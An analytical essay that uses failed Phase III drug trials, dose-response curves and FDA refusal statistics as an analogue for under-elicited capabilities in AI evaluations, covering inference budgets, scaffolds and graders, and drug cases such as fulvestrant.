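# Phase III Drug Failures from Poor Dose Finding as an Analogue of Under-Elicited AI Capability

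## Drug trials, dose finding and capability elicitation

A clinical trial tests a drug at a particular dose and schedule, in patients with a particular form of the disease, against a particular measure of success. If the trial fails, the drug may be useless, or its developers may have chosen one of these conditions badly. Failed tests of artificial intelligence are ambiguous in the same way. A model that fails to break into a practice computer network may lack the skill, or the testers may have allowed it too little computation, given it poor tools or marked a correct answer wrong. In AI research, elicitation means trying to get a model to perform as well as it can, and under-elicitation means testing that fails to reveal an ability the model has.

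A trial of asundexian, a pill that blocks a clotting protein, stopped early because the drug was much worse than the standard drug apixaban at preventing strokes in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. *The OCEANIC trial journey* (Caso, ten Cate and van Gelder, 2026) compares that result with a second trial, which added the same 50 mg a day to antiplatelet drugs after a stroke of a different origin and cut further strokes by about a quarter. The FDA, the US drug regulator, approved asundexian for that use in November 2026.

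### The trial phases and the choice of dose

Developers test a drug in people in stages, and FDA's *Step 3*, a guide for patients, gives the usual size and length of each. Phase I takes several months and 20 to 100 people, and shows how much of the drug the body tolerates. In Phase II, which takes up to two years and up to several hundred patients, developers look for signs that the drug works and for a dose at which it does. Phase III trials, with 300 to 3,000 patients over one to four years, are meant to confirm the benefit. By the guide's rough figures, 70% of drugs move on from Phase I, 33% from Phase II and 25 to 30% from Phase III, so six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter Phase I get through all three phases.

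The FDA's guidance on designing clinical studies calls the numbered phases "a description and not a requirement", and developers may overlap or merge them. Studies differ more clearly in purpose. Exploratory studies, usually Phase II, refine the regimen (dose, timing, route, duration and accompanying drugs), the target population and the endpoint, which is the outcome that decides the trial. Confirmatory studies, usually Phase III, then test the resulting combination. A mistake in Phase II therefore tends to surface in Phase III, when it is much more expensive.

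Dose finding runs through all of this. Phase I sets a ceiling. According to *Derisking Phase II Clinical Trials in Heart Failure*, the early part of Phase II narrows the options and the later part refines them, and in some cases the choice continues into Phase III. What the developers are after is the dose-response curve, the relation between the amount given and the size of the effect. One common form for it, which Koenig, Krasnozhon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed MCP‐Mod for Pairwise Comparisons of Several Doses With a Control*, use among their candidates, is

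$$E(d) = E_{max} \cdot \frac{d}{ED_{50} + d}$$

where $d$ is the dose, $E_{max}$ the largest effect the drug can have and $ED_{50}$ the dose that gives half of it. Their example is a trial in nerve pain with three doses, rescaled to 0.1, 0.4 and 1. If $ED_{50}$ is 0.05, the lowest dose gives 70% of the effect of the highest. If $ED_{50}$ is 0.7, it gives 21%. Both values were on the planners' list of plausible curves, so a developer who carried only the lowest dose forward could have had a good drug or an apparent dud, depending on a number nobody yet knew.

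Choosing a high dose does not guarantee that a trial will show a drug's benefit. The FDA's *Dose-Response Information to Support Drug Registration* (1994) describes drugs whose effect falls again at higher doses, and notes that toxic doses can lead patients to stop a treatment that would have helped them. Researchers also have to choose more than the amount given. *Bayesian dose selection design for a binary outcome* includes intensity, duration and frequency in its definition of "dose", and notes that no single trial can investigate them all.

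The main reason not to carry several doses into Phase III and choose among them there is the loss of power, the probability that a trial detects an effect of a stated size if the effect exists. The nerve-pain trial split 400 patients evenly among three doses and a placebo. Suppose the drug improves pain by 0.3 standard deviations at every dose. A trial of one dose against placebo would put 200 patients in each group, the standard error of the difference would be $\sqrt{1/200 + 1/200} = 0.10$, and the usual 5% test would have power of about 85%. With 100 patients in each of four groups, the standard error rises to 0.14 and the power for any given dose drops to about 56%, or about 39% if the statisticians divide the 5% threshold by three to allow for three chances of a false positive. With that stricter threshold, the chance that at least one dose passes is about 64%, still well below the 85%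 for a single-dose trial.

After a proper Phase II, Phase III relies on "1, or at most 2, doses", according to Koenig and colleagues. The FDA guideline likewise cites sample size as the reason very large trials typically use a single dose. It adds that early dose-response studies may reduce the number of failed Phase III trials, which suggests that some of those trials fail because of the dose.

### Four causes of a negative trial

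The simplest reason a trial fails is that the treatment doesn't work. *Positive and negative AIT trials*, a review of allergy immunotherapy, gives this first, as the main reason for failure. It should be the starting assumption, because developers have a motive to prefer other explanations.

A second cause is the wrong dose or regimen. In *How to optimise drug study design*, Vermeulen, van den Anker and colleagues (2016) distinguish this from lack of power: a trial can enrol plenty of patients and still fail because the dose produces too little exposure, or concentration of the drug in the body. They use children as their example. Doctors often scale the adult dose by body weight, but organs do not mature in proportion to weight, so the scaled dose can be too low or too high. Adding patients to an underdosed trial would only measure the lack of effect at that dose more precisely.

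The third cause is testing a drug in the wrong patients. *Beyond the P Value*, a framework for reading cancer trials, gives the example of gefitinib, which failed in lung cancer patients at large but then proved to benefit those whose tumours carried a particular mutation. Other examples are conjectures. *Drug repurposing*, a review of why companies abandon drugs, cites a suggestion that nelivaptan looked ineffective because investigators tried it in chronic depression and anxiety, when its target in the brain is active mainly under acute stress. That may be right, but investigators could plausibly blame the choice of patients for nearly any failed drug.

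Finally, the measurement may be too weak, because of a poor endpoint or too few patients. In an earlier Phase II trial of asundexian, brain lesions visible only on scans made up about 75% of the events, which may have masked an effect on actual strokes, according to *Factor XI Inhibition for Ischemic Stroke Secondary Prevention*. Small samples can also mask an effect. *Bayesian probabilistic statements for communicating clinical trial results* reanalysed 130 negative trials and found a probability above 90% that the treatment beat the control for 23 of the 113 outcomes expressed as ratios. That probability includes benefits too small to matter, so the 23 outcomes can't be read as a count of useful drugs that were abandoned.

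In *Replication of null results*, Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2024) show that two non-significant studies in a row need not be evidence that an effect is absent, because sufficiently small samples will almost always produce that pattern. Ten AI evaluations that share one tight budget likewise provide much less evidence than ten independent evaluations would.

The four causes can also act together, and a negative result does not show which were responsible. Caso and colleagues discuss the patients, the dose and the underlying biology as possible explanations for asundexian's failure in atrial fibrillation.

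### What elicitation involves

A language model by itself only produces text. To find out whether it can repair a program or solve a research problem, evaluators have to build a test around it and choose each part of the test.

The prompt contains the task and the rules. Tools, such as a command line, let the model act. A scaffold is software that connects the model to the tools. It passes the model's commands to the tools, returns the results, records earlier steps and prompts the model for the next one. This repeats until the model submits an answer or uses up its inference budget, the number of tokens (fragments of words) it may use on one attempt. Evaluators also decide how many attempts to allow. A grader then marks the answer. The grader may be a program that runs the repaired code, or a second language model that compares the answer with a key.

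McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), working mainly at the UK's AI Security Institute, describe one such set-up in full in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They ran six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, through five sets of tasks with a single scaffold. They allowed 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, between ten and a thousand times the usual default. When the record of an attempt grew past 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced the older part with a summary written by the model, so that the attempt could continue beyond the model's context window. Each model made five independent attempts at a task and could submit up to 999 answers in each attempt. Feedback after each answer showed whether it was correct in one condition, and only that it had been saved in the other.

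These choices affected scores unevenly. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many disciplines, resubmission added 25.2 percentage points when the model was told whether its answer was right and 9.3 when it was not told. Larger budgets added about 12 points on that exam and on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, but almost nothing on a software test and a medical one. McFadyen and colleagues limit this last finding to their own protocol, because another scaffold, other tools or a different way of dividing the tokens might still bring gains.

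The main analysis credited an attempt if any of its submissions was correct. Solve rates fell on most of the task sets when only the first or only the last submission counted. The more generous scoring shows what a model can achieve, which matters for judging danger, but an ordinary user who cannot tell the right answer from the wrong ones would not get that performance.

Fine-tuning, the last component, means further training on material related to the task. AI companies treat it as part of elicitation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's policy, which lists fine-tuning alongside prompting, scaffolds, tools and teams of models, and calls for as much effort as the people who might misuse the model could make. The reviewers gave that passage 75% on their scale and wanted specifics, such as how much computation the fine-tuning would use. Fine-tuning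 changes the model, whereas the other components leave it as it was, just as raising a drug's dose leaves the molecule the same. A model that passes after fine-tuning may therefore have learned the skill during the extra training.

### Pairing the parts

| Drug trial | AI evaluation | What should hold if the pairing is sound |
|---|---|---|
| Dose | Inference budget | Performance rises with tokens and levels off, as an effect does with dose |
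| Regimen | Scaffold | A new scaffold changes the result even at the same budget |
| Patients enrolled | Models and tasks chosen | Failure in one group leaves success in another possible |
| Drug level in the blood | Transcript checks | Records of the attempts expose runs in which the model had no fair chance |
| Endpoint | Grader | A bad measure hides real successes |

Each row is a hypothesis to be tested, and some look weaker than others. A full regimen includes the dose, while a scaffold and a budget are separate settings. The row on patients is the loosest match, because the model is the thing under test and so is more like the drug than the patient. Only the tasks resemble the people on whom a drug must work. The row on drug levels assumes a practice that medicine has partly adopted. The FDA guideline describes taking a few blood samples from most Phase II and Phase III patients, which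 can reveal a relation between concentration and effect even when everyone received the same dose. McFadyen and colleagues did something similar on a modest scale when they re-ran every attempt that had hit a time limit.

### The probability behind a negative result

Given a negative result, how likely is it that the effect or the ability exists? Let $p$ be the probability, before the test, that it exists, $w$ the power of the test and $\alpha$ its rate of false positives. Then

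$$P(\text{exists} \mid \text{negative}) = \frac{p(1-w)}{p(1-w) + (1-p)(1-\alpha)}$$

*The Burden of the “False‐Negatives” in Clinical Development* (Burt, Button and colleagues, 2017) takes typical power in current practice to be 50% for Phase II trials and 90% for Phase III. If three drugs in ten work and $\alpha$ is 5%, there is an 18% chance that a drug works despite a negative Phase II result, and a 4% chance that it works despite a negative Phase III result.

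The 4% chance that a drug works despite a negative Phase III trial is too low, because the trial's 90% chance of detecting a working drug assumes that the dose is right. If there is a 30% chance that the developers chose a dose with no effect, the trial's chance of detecting a working drug falls to about 65%, and the 4% rises to 14%. The sample-size calculation leaves out this risk. Evaluators of AI models are in a worse position, because no standard formula gives the chance that a particular scaffold and budget would bring out an ability of a given size.

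One could try to measure the answer directly by repeating failed tests with a better method and calculating the overturned share, the proportion of first failures that become successes. This share is hard to measure for drugs. Burt and colleagues observe that developers usually drop false negatives from further testing, which limits what anyone can learn about them. The failures that do get a second trial are presumably those that someone still had reason to think would work.

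## How many late-stage drug failures are attributed to dose or population

Nobody can rerun every failed trial at a better dose, so we have to count how often regulators, companies and researchers cited the dose or the patients when explaining the failures. Many people in drug development expect that count to be high. In *Why Drugs Fail in Late Stages of Development*, Parasrampuria, Benet and Sharma (2018) examined late failures from the preceding decade and stressed the choice of dose and regimen, exposure at the site where the drug acts, and the search for patients likely to respond. They think companies could have avoided some of these failures with more disciplined early work, and that current science cannot explain others. Case studies like these can show that a cause is possible, but not how common it is.

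### Applications that the FDA refused

In 2014, Leonard Sacks of the FDA and his colleagues published a count that lists dose separately. They read the agency's letters and reviews for all 302 new molecular entities (active ingredients never before marketed in the United States) that companies first submitted between 2000 and 2012. The FDA approved 151 at the first attempt and refused the other 151. It approved 71 of the refused drugs after one or more resubmissions and never approved the remaining 80.

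| Problem cited in the first refusal | Drugs | Share of the 151 refused |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the dose | 24 | 15.9% |
| Endpoint that did not reflect a meaningful benefit | 20 | 13.2% |
| Conflicting results on different endpoints | 20 | 13.2% |
| Poor efficacy compared with standard care | 20 | 13.2% |
| Conflicting results between trials or sites | 17 | 11.3% |
| Unrepresentative study population | 11 | 7.3% |

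The rows overlap because the FDA can object to several things at once. Of the 151 refused drugs, 89 had efficacy deficiencies and 80 had safety deficiencies, so at least 18 had both. Between 24 and 55 drugs, or 16% to 36% of refusals, had a design flaw involving dose, population or unsuitable endpoints. The lower figure assumes that every drug with a population or endpoint problem also had a dose problem, and the higher figure assumes that no drug had more than one of the three. For dose and population alone, the range is 24 to 35 drugs, or 16% to 23%.

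The dose category, as described by The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet, covers uncertainty about the dose that would "maximize efficacy and minimize safety risks". A drug could fall into it even after a successful trial, if reviewers suspected that half the dose would work equally well and cause fewer side effects. The 24 drugs are therefore cases in which the company had left a question about the dose open, not cases in which someone had shown a drug to be ineffective at one dose and effective at another.

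Some of them may have involved doses that were too high, whereas the comparison with under-elicited AI capability mainly concerns doses that were too low. The review *Drug repurposing* cites an argument that developers often choose the highest acceptable dose instead of the best one, to widen the gap between drug and placebo. If this is common, much of the uncertainty about dose concerns patients who received too much.

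The 24 drugs are 15.9% of the 151 refusals but only 7.9% of all 302 applications. *D3 Receptor-Targeted Cariprazine*, a review of a psychiatric drug, repeats the figure as 15.9% of "applications", which a reader could easily take to mean about one in six of all submissions. Treating the refusals as a sample of what the FDA would refuse under similar conditions gives a 95% interval of about 11% to 23% for the share with a dose problem.

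A more serious limitation is that Sacks and his colleagues could only study drugs that companies had submitted. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human testing never get that far, according to the FDA's *22 Case Studies Where Phase 2 and Phase 3 Trials Had Divergent Results* (2017). A company whose Phase III trial has plainly failed will usually not apply for approval, so a drug that showed no benefit because its developer picked too low a dose would probably be absent from the 302. The refusals don't show whether the missing drugs include a higher share of dosing errors than the submitted ones or are mostly drugs that do not work at any dose.

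### Drugs that failed in pivotal trials

*Failure of Investigational Drugs in Late-Stage Clinical Development* (Hwang, Carpenter and colleagues, 2016) followed 640 new drugs, biological products and vaccines that entered pivotal trials between 1998 and 2008, including those that were later abandoned. Companies intend to use pivotal trials as the basis for approval, and about 95% of these were Phase III. By the end of 2015, the FDA had approved 230 of the products, regulators elsewhere had approved another 66, and 344 had failed.

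The researchers assigned each failure one primary reason. They attributed 195 failures to efficacy (57%), 59 to safety (17%) and 74 to commercial or other strategic causes (22%). They could find no reason for the other 16. Efficacy failures included drugs that showed no statistically significant benefit over their comparators.

None of these categories is specific to a wrong dose, and a failure caused by one could be classed under any of them. If patients receive too little of a good drug, the trial shows no benefit and the failure is classed under efficacy. If they receive too much, side effects may stop the trial and the failure is classed under safety. A small company that picks a poor dose may run out of money before it can try another, and the failure may then be classed as commercial. Products from small and medium-sized companies did fail for commercial reasons more often than those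 from large ones, though there are many simpler explanations for that. Failures caused by choosing the wrong patients or the wrong endpoint are classed under efficacy, along with failures of inert drugs.

The explanations also came largely from the companies. The team searched regulatory filings, press releases, annual reports, investor calls, analysts' notes and the scientific literature. Journals had published the pivotal results for only 138 of the 344 failed products, and 6 of the 74 that failed for commercial reasons. Even among the 59 safety failures, 21 involved undisclosed problems or a demand for further safety testing. Anyone re-examining these trials for signs of a bad dose would lack published results for most of them.

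Industry-wide counts of attrition, the loss of drugs during development, have the same problem. *Drug Development and the Use of Induced Pluripotent Stem Cell-Derived Cardiomyocytes* cites two. Of 148 failures in 2011 and 2012, 105 had a stated reason, which was lack of efficacy for 56% of those and safety for 28%. Of 218 failures from 2013 to 2015, 174 had a stated reason, with lack of efficacy accounting for 52% and safety for 24%.

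The percentages exclude unexplained failures. If none of the 44 unexplained failures from 2013 to 2015 involved efficacy, the efficacy share falls from 52% to about 41%. If all of them did, it rises to about 62%. Both counts also classify drugs with an insufficient therapeutic index, meaning too small a gap between the helpful and harmful doses, as safety failures. These failures concern dose, but not necessarily a mistaken choice of dose, because some drugs may have no dose that is both effective and safe enough. For those drugs, better dose finding would only have revealed the problem sooner.

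Older figures do not isolate dosing failures either. In *Need for NAMs*, Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2026) gathered 36 sets of figures on reasons for failure from 17 publications, covering 1963 to 2016. On average, 77% of failures had what they call biological reasons, which include efficacy, safety and how the body absorbs and processes a drug. The share stayed between about 70% and 84% in every decade. The researchers interpret the 77% as a sign that animal tests predict human results poorly, and they acknowledge that several of them belong to organisations that oppose animal experiments or develop alternatives to them. The category is so broad that someone who believed most drugs fail because of bad dosing could cite the same figure, which makes it weak evidence for either view.

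### Cases in which a promising Phase II result did not hold

The FDA's 2017 report describes 22 drugs, vaccines and devices that had promising Phase II results but disappointing Phase III results. In 14 cases the Phase III trials did not confirm effectiveness, in one they did not confirm safety, and in seven they confirmed neither. FDA staff chose the cases from a larger pool to cover many diseases and kinds of product, and they state that they did not try to explain the failures or estimate how often Phase II results are misleading. The share of cases involving effectiveness, 21 of 22, is therefore not an estimate of the share among all Phase III failures.

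A low dose is a poor explanation for some of these failures. Torcetrapib was meant to prevent heart attacks by raising "good" cholesterol and lowering "bad" cholesterol. In a Phase III trial with more than 15,000 participants, the dose was large enough to do both, but people who took the drug were 25% more likely to have a major cardiac event than those on placebo, and 58% more likely to die.

Brivanib, a liver cancer drug, is a similar case. Later trials confirmed that it acted against tumours, but patients who took it lived a median of 9.5 months, compared with 9.9 months for those who took the existing drug, sorafenib. Patients also tolerated brivanib less well than sorafenib, which would have left little room for a higher dose.

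The case of a skin patch made from capsaicin, the substance that makes chillies hot, suggests a problem with the choice of patients more than the dose. The FDA had approved the 8% patch for nerve pain after shingles, and its maker then tried the same strength for nerve pain caused by HIV. Only one of two trials, with 800 patients between them, was positive, and the FDA's advisers found no substantial evidence of a benefit. The obvious explanation is that the patch works for one kind of nerve pain and not the other, but chance could also explain why the two HIV trials disagreed.

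V710, a vaccine against staph infections, is the hardest case to interpret because the schedule, the patients and the endpoint all changed between Phase II and Phase III. In Phase II, 206 kidney dialysis patients received the vaccine or a placebo on days 1, 28 and 180, and the researchers measured antibodies. In Phase III, almost 8,000 patients awaiting chest surgery received a single injection of vaccine or placebo, and the researchers counted infections. There were 2.6 infections per 100 person-years with the vaccine and 3.2 with placebo, a difference too small to show that the vaccine worked.

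The missing second and third injections may not explain V710's failure. The antibody response in Phase II had already appeared by day 28, and in Phase III, vaccinated patients who caught an infection died or suffered failure of several organs more often than unvaccinated patients who did. More injections might well have made matters worse. Finding out which change mattered would have required varying the schedule while keeping the patients and the endpoint the same, and the two existing trials don't provide that comparison.

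Attributing a drug's failure to its dose implies that the drug would have passed at another dose, but in most cases no trial has tested this. A company can strengthen the claim by checking whether enough of the drug reached its target, as Pfizer did in a review of 44 of its own programmes. Without such a check or a second trial, the evidence may not show whether the dose or the molecule was at fault.

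### What a poor choice of dose could do to Phase III

Even if how often the dose was to blame cannot be determined from the records, it may be possible to estimate how many failures poor doses would be expected to cause. Antonijevic and colleagues simulated how dose choice changes success in Phase III. The mechanism can be followed by hand using the nerve-pain example from the previous section, in which the doses are 0.1, 0.4 and 1 and the half-maximum dose $ED_{50}$ might be 0.05 or 0.7.

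Suppose again that the highest dose improves pain by 0.3 standard deviations, and that a Phase III trial compares one dose with placebo at a standard error of 0.10. The effect at a lower dose $d$ is

$$0.3 \times \frac{d/(ED_{50}+d)}{1/(ED_{50}+1)}$$

and the power of the trial follows from dividing that effect by 0.10 and comparing the result with the usual threshold of 1.96.

| Dose taken into Phase III | Power if $ED_{50}$ is 0.05 | Power if $ED_{50}$ is 0.7 |
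|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 56% | 9% |
| 0.4 | 80% | 46% |
| 1 | 85% | 85% |

If its dose-response curve rises slowly, a drug that would pass 85% of the time at the top dose passes only 9% of the time at the bottom dose. A cautious developer who doesn't know the curve and takes the middle dose does better, passing 63% of the time on average if the two possible curves are equally likely.

The share of all Phase III failures due to dose also depends on how many of the drugs work at all. Suppose that half of 100 drugs are inert, the other half are like the one above, and there are no false positives. If every developer takes the middle dose, about 31 drugs succeed and 69 fail. About 11 of those failures (16%) would have succeeded at the top dose. If every developer takes the lowest dose, the share rises to 31%. If only a quarter of the drugs work, the shares drop to about 7% for the middle dose and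 14% for the lowest.

The 16% is close to the FDA's 15.9% only by coincidence, since different inputs would have changed it. The example also assumes that patients can tolerate the top dose. If many would stop taking it, the middle dose could be the better choice, and failures at that dose would no longer count as dosing errors. The example still shows that inert drugs can easily outnumber badly dosed ones among the failures, even when developers choose doses rather poorly. Knowing how strongly dose affects a good drug's chance of success is not enough to work out how many failed drugs were good.

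### More recent counts

Pennings, Boruah and Zwiers (2026), in *Clinical evidence deficiencies drive CHMP negative opinions and pre-opinion withdrawals*, examined 47 unsuccessful applications for new medicines in the European Union between 2021 and 2025. The European regulator's committee issued a negative opinion on 16, and companies withdrew the other 31 before it gave one. Unlike Hwang and colleagues, they could count several problems for each application. They found objections to study design in 36 applications, insufficient evidence of efficacy in 33, and objections to safety in 20.

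Design problems and efficacy problems each appeared in 13 of the 16 refusals, so at least 10 refused applications had both. The researchers suggest that flawed designs undermined the evidence of efficacy, and that many of the objections may reflect the development strategy rather than the product. This is plausible, but all three researchers work at a consultancy that advises companies on regulatory strategy, so they have some interest in the conclusion.

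They list several recurring design objections, none of them about dose: uncontrolled trials where a randomised trial was feasible, endpoints of unproven relevance, subgroups that companies picked after seeing the results, follow-up that was too short, and proposed uses that nobody could turn into a testable hypothesis.

Eight of the 31 withdrawn applications drew a major objection to the wording of the proposed use, often because the company wanted to sell the drug to a broader group than the one it had studied. In such cases the trial may have found a real benefit in the patients it enrolled, but the company's claim extended beyond them. This is nearly the reverse of a drug failing because its trial enrolled the wrong people.

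Some recent studies define failure so differently that their figures can't be added to these. *Determinants of clinical trial failure in multiple sclerosis* classes 71 of 282 trials as failed, mostly because they stopped for reasons such as low recruitment (20 trials), unspecified business decisions (19) or logistics (9). Another 20 gave no reason. Of the 211 trials it classes as having ended normally, 203 had run to completion, which a trial of an ineffective dose can also do. In *New drug submissions in Canada*, which covers December 2015 to the end of 2022, the regulator approved 257 of 272 new drugs and generally published little or nothing about the deficiencies it found in the rest.

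*Drug repurposing* groups dose with the choice of patients, endpoints and disease under "research design decisions". Of the 76 articles it found on why companies abandon promising drugs, 12 mention such decisions and 59 mention efficacy. The 12 articles make up 15.8% of the total, which is almost exactly the FDA's figure for dose, but the match is a coincidence because this percentage counts articles rather than drugs. The wider collection they come from also includes news stories and opinion pieces. Several articles could discuss the same famous failure, and hundreds of obscure failures could go unmentioned.

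Better material became available in 2025, when the FDA published more than 200 of the letters in which it had declined to approve applications between 2020 and 2024. It later released another 89, for applications that were pending or withdrawn. According to RAPS's *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters*, the agency said in its press release that companies often misrepresent the reasons for a refusal to their investors and the public. PharmaVoice, a trade publication, mentions one such discrepancy, between what Corcept Therapeutics told investors about the refusal of its drug for Cushing's syndrome and what the FDA had written. Such misrepresentation can distort counts that depend on press releases and investor calls, as the one by Hwang and colleagues partly does.

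Someone could now go through the letters and record every objection to dose, as Sacks and his colleagues did for the earlier period, but two things would complicate the work. A batch of 14 letters that the FDA released in July 2026 mostly concerned product quality and manufacturing sites, according to PharmaVoice, and changing the dose would not fix those problems. A single letter can also contain many objections. *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* examined 103 cases in which the agency had declined to begin a review, and found 644 reasons, with a median of four per letter. Only about a third of the letters cited a single kind of deficiency. Assigning one cause to each letter would have discarded most of what the FDA had written.

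### The range, and the meaning of 47%

The evidence is fairly clear for drugs that reach the FDA. Between 2000 and 2012, uncertainty about the dose was a factor in about one in six refusals, and an unrepresentative study population was a factor in about one in fourteen. These problems were common, but they were not the main reason for refusal.

The share of pivotal-trial failures attributable to dose or population could be anywhere from near zero to more than 74%, based on the figures from Hwang and colleagues. It would be near zero if almost all the efficacy failures were inert drugs and the toxic drugs were toxic at every useful dose. If a better dose could have rescued every product that failed on efficacy or safety, the share would be 74%, and higher still if some of the commercial and unexplained failures were also dosing errors. Neither extreme is believable. Something between a tenth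 and a quarter seems reasonable, but that is a judgement based on the refusals and the worked example rather than a count of failed trials, so it is only a guess if used as a prior for AI evaluations.

The FDA eventually approved 71 of the 151 drugs it had first refused, or 47%. This figure is the most likely to mislead, because readers may wrongly conclude that nearly half of negative verdicts on new drugs are mistaken.

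But a refusal doesn't necessarily mean that a trial failed. Reuters Events' *Patient-Centered Clinical Trials* lists the four kinds of deficiency that Sacks and his colleagues recorded as safety, efficacy, manufacturing and its controls, and labelling. A company can correct a label or a production process without treating another patient. The timing suggests that many companies made corrections like these. Half of the 71 drugs gained approval within 435 days of the first unsuccessful submission, and the quickest took 47. That leaves little time for a new Phase III trial, since the company would also have to prepare a new application and wait for the FDA's review.

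The FDA was much less likely to approve a refused drug later if it had efficacy deficiencies. It eventually approved 28 of the 89 drugs that had them (31%) and 43 of the 62 that did not (69%), so the overall rate of 47% averages two very different groups. Safety deficiencies made almost no difference, with later approval rates of 46% for drugs that had them and 48% for drugs that did not.

Even the 31% is not the overturned share, because that share counts only repeated tests. A drug could have an efficacy deficiency because its trials had shown no benefit, measured the wrong thing or disagreed with one another. The FDA might then accept a new analysis, or approve the drug for a narrower use, without a repeat of the original test. The 61 drugs with efficacy deficiencies that the FDA never approved may not all have had a second trial, so nobody knows how many would have passed one.

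The 47% is the share of initially refused drugs that later gained approval. A false-negative rate is the share of working drugs that a test misses, so its denominator has to include the working drugs that passed the first time. The FDA eventually approved 222 drugs, 71 of which it had initially refused. Even if every refusal were a failed test and every approved drug worked, the false-negative rate would be 32%, not 47%.

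The distinction is easier to see in AI testing. Suppose the organisers of a benchmark reject half of the entries, many of them because the developers did not supply complete logs, and then accept nearly half of the rejected entries once the logs arrive. The models would be no more capable the second time, and no one would have reported that they lacked the ability. To learn how often a test misses an ability, the organisers would have to take models that had attempted the tasks and failed, and rerun them with a larger budget or a better scaffold.

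## Dose size and inference budget

The simplest way to repeat a failed test is to use a higher dose of the drug or a larger token budget for the model. Whether that helps depends on how steeply the effect was still rising at the amount first tried, which a single failed test doesn't show.

### The Emax curve and the power of a trial

The dose-response formula in the opening section left out the people who take no drug. The full version, known as the Emax model, includes them:

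$$E(d) = E_0 + \frac{E_{max} \cdot d}{ED_{50} + d}$$

$E(d)$ is now the average response at dose $d$, and $E_0$ is the response to placebo, a dose of zero. As before, $E_{max}$ is the most the drug can add, and $ED_{50}$ is the dose that adds half of that. A placebo-controlled trial estimates the difference $E(d) - E_0$, so the placebo response cancels out, even when it is much larger than the drug's effect.

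The curve is steep at low doses and then flattens, and doubling a dose at most doubles its effect. A dose of twice $ED_{50}$ gives two thirds of the maximum effect, but reaching 90% takes nine times $ED_{50}$.

Suppose that a company plans a trial to have 90% power if the drug delivers its full effect. With a two-sided 5% test, the drug passes if its measured advantage over placebo is more than 1.96 standard errors. The measured advantage varies by chance around the true one, and 90% of the time it falls no more than 1.28 standard errors short. The true advantage therefore has to be 1.96 + 1.28 = 3.24 standard errors. If the company has chosen a dose that delivers half the effect, the true advantage is only 1.62 standard errors, and the bar is still 1.96. The power is then

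$$\Phi(1.62 - 1.96) = \Phi(-0.34) \approx 0.37$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $x$. The same steps give the power at other doses.

| Dose as a multiple of $ED_{50}$ | Share of the full effect | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 19% |
| 1 | 50% | 37% |
| 2 | 67% | 58% |
| 4 | 80% | 74% |
| 9 | 90% | 83% |

At 37% power, a trial of a drug that works fails nearly two times in three. The company could restore 90% power at the same dose by enrolling four times as many patients, which would halve the standard error, but it would first have to know that the dose was the problem. Lisovskaja and Burman (2012), in *On the choice of doses for phase III clinical trials*, point out that the dose-finding trials before Phase III are fairly small and often can't estimate the dose-response curve precisely, so they think it reasonable to consider taking two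 doses into Phase III.

### Fulvestrant

Fulvestrant is an injected drug that blocks the oestrogen receptor in oestrogen-dependent breast cancers. *Early phase clinical trials in oncology* (Jaki, Burdon and colleagues, 2023) presents it as a case of dose finding gone wrong. The Phase II trial of the long-acting injection enrolled 19 women whose cancer had progressed on tamoxifen, an older hormonal drug. Four of them started on 100 mg and moved up to 250 mg a month, the highest dose anyone received, and the other 15 received 250 mg from the beginning.

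There were signs that fulvestrant's dose-response curve had not flattened by 250 mg. *Final Overall Survival* (Di Leo, Jerusalem and colleagues, 2013) reports that in studies of women awaiting surgery, higher doses, up to 250 mg, reduced oestrogen receptor levels and a marker of cell growth more than lower doses did.

The 250 mg dose of fulvestrant was still good enough for approval. In two Phase III trials, it performed about as well as anastrozole, another hormonal drug, in women whose cancer had come back or progressed after earlier hormonal treatment. It did less well against tamoxifen in a trial of 581 women who had never had hormonal treatment or had stopped it at least a year before. *Endocrine and Targeted Therapy for Hormone-Receptor-Positive, HER2-Negative Advanced Breast Cancer* reports that the median time to progression was 6.8 months on fulvestrant and 8.3 months on tamoxifen.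 That difference could have been chance (p = 0.088), but the trial gave no reason to prefer fulvestrant.

The CONFIRM trial then compared two doses of fulvestrant in 736 postmenopausal women whose cancer had returned or progressed after hormonal treatment. One group received 250 mg every 28 days. The other received 500 mg on the same days and an extra 500 mg on day 14. Placebo injections kept the women and their doctors from knowing who received which dose. The higher dose reduced the risk of progression or death by 20% (p = 0.006). Median survival was 26.4 months with 500 mg and 22.3 months with 250 mg. Serious side effects affected 9.7% of patients on 500 mg and 7.2% on 250 mg. The European Union approved the 500 mg dose in March 2010, the United States that September and Japan in November 2011.

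The progression result is more secure than the survival result because progression was the trial's primary endpoint. Di Leo and colleagues call the survival analysis exploratory. They planned it after an earlier analysis, when about half of the women had died and the difference in survival was not yet significant (p = 0.09). A Chinese trial of the same two doses, *Fulvestrant 500 mg vs 250 mg in postmenopausal women*, also favored the higher dose, with a median time to progression of 8.0 months on 500 mg and 4.0 months on 250 mg. However, it had only 221 patients, and its confidence interval did not rule out the possibility that the doses were equally effective.

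Because of the extra injection in CONFIRM, women in the higher-dose group received 1,000 mg in their first four weeks, four times as much as the other group. After that, they received twice as much. The trial therefore can't separate the benefit of the early loading from that of the larger monthly dose.

It also does not prove that 500 mg would have beaten tamoxifen. The nearest evidence is FALCON, a later trial in which women on 500 mg went a median of 16.6 months without progression, compared with 13.8 months for women on anastrozole, according to *Emerging therapies for breast cancer*. At 250 mg, fulvestrant had only equalled anastrozole, but those women were at a later stage of treatment. Fulvestrant is good evidence that a company can take too low a dose through Phase III and onto the market, but weaker evidence that a higher dose can turn a failure into a success, because the lower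 dose had already succeeded.

### Zuranolone

Zuranolone, Sage Therapeutics' 14-day oral treatment for depression, failed in Phase III at 30 mg and then passed at 50 mg. There is little reason in the results to think that the higher dose made the difference, although the case seems to fit the pattern better.

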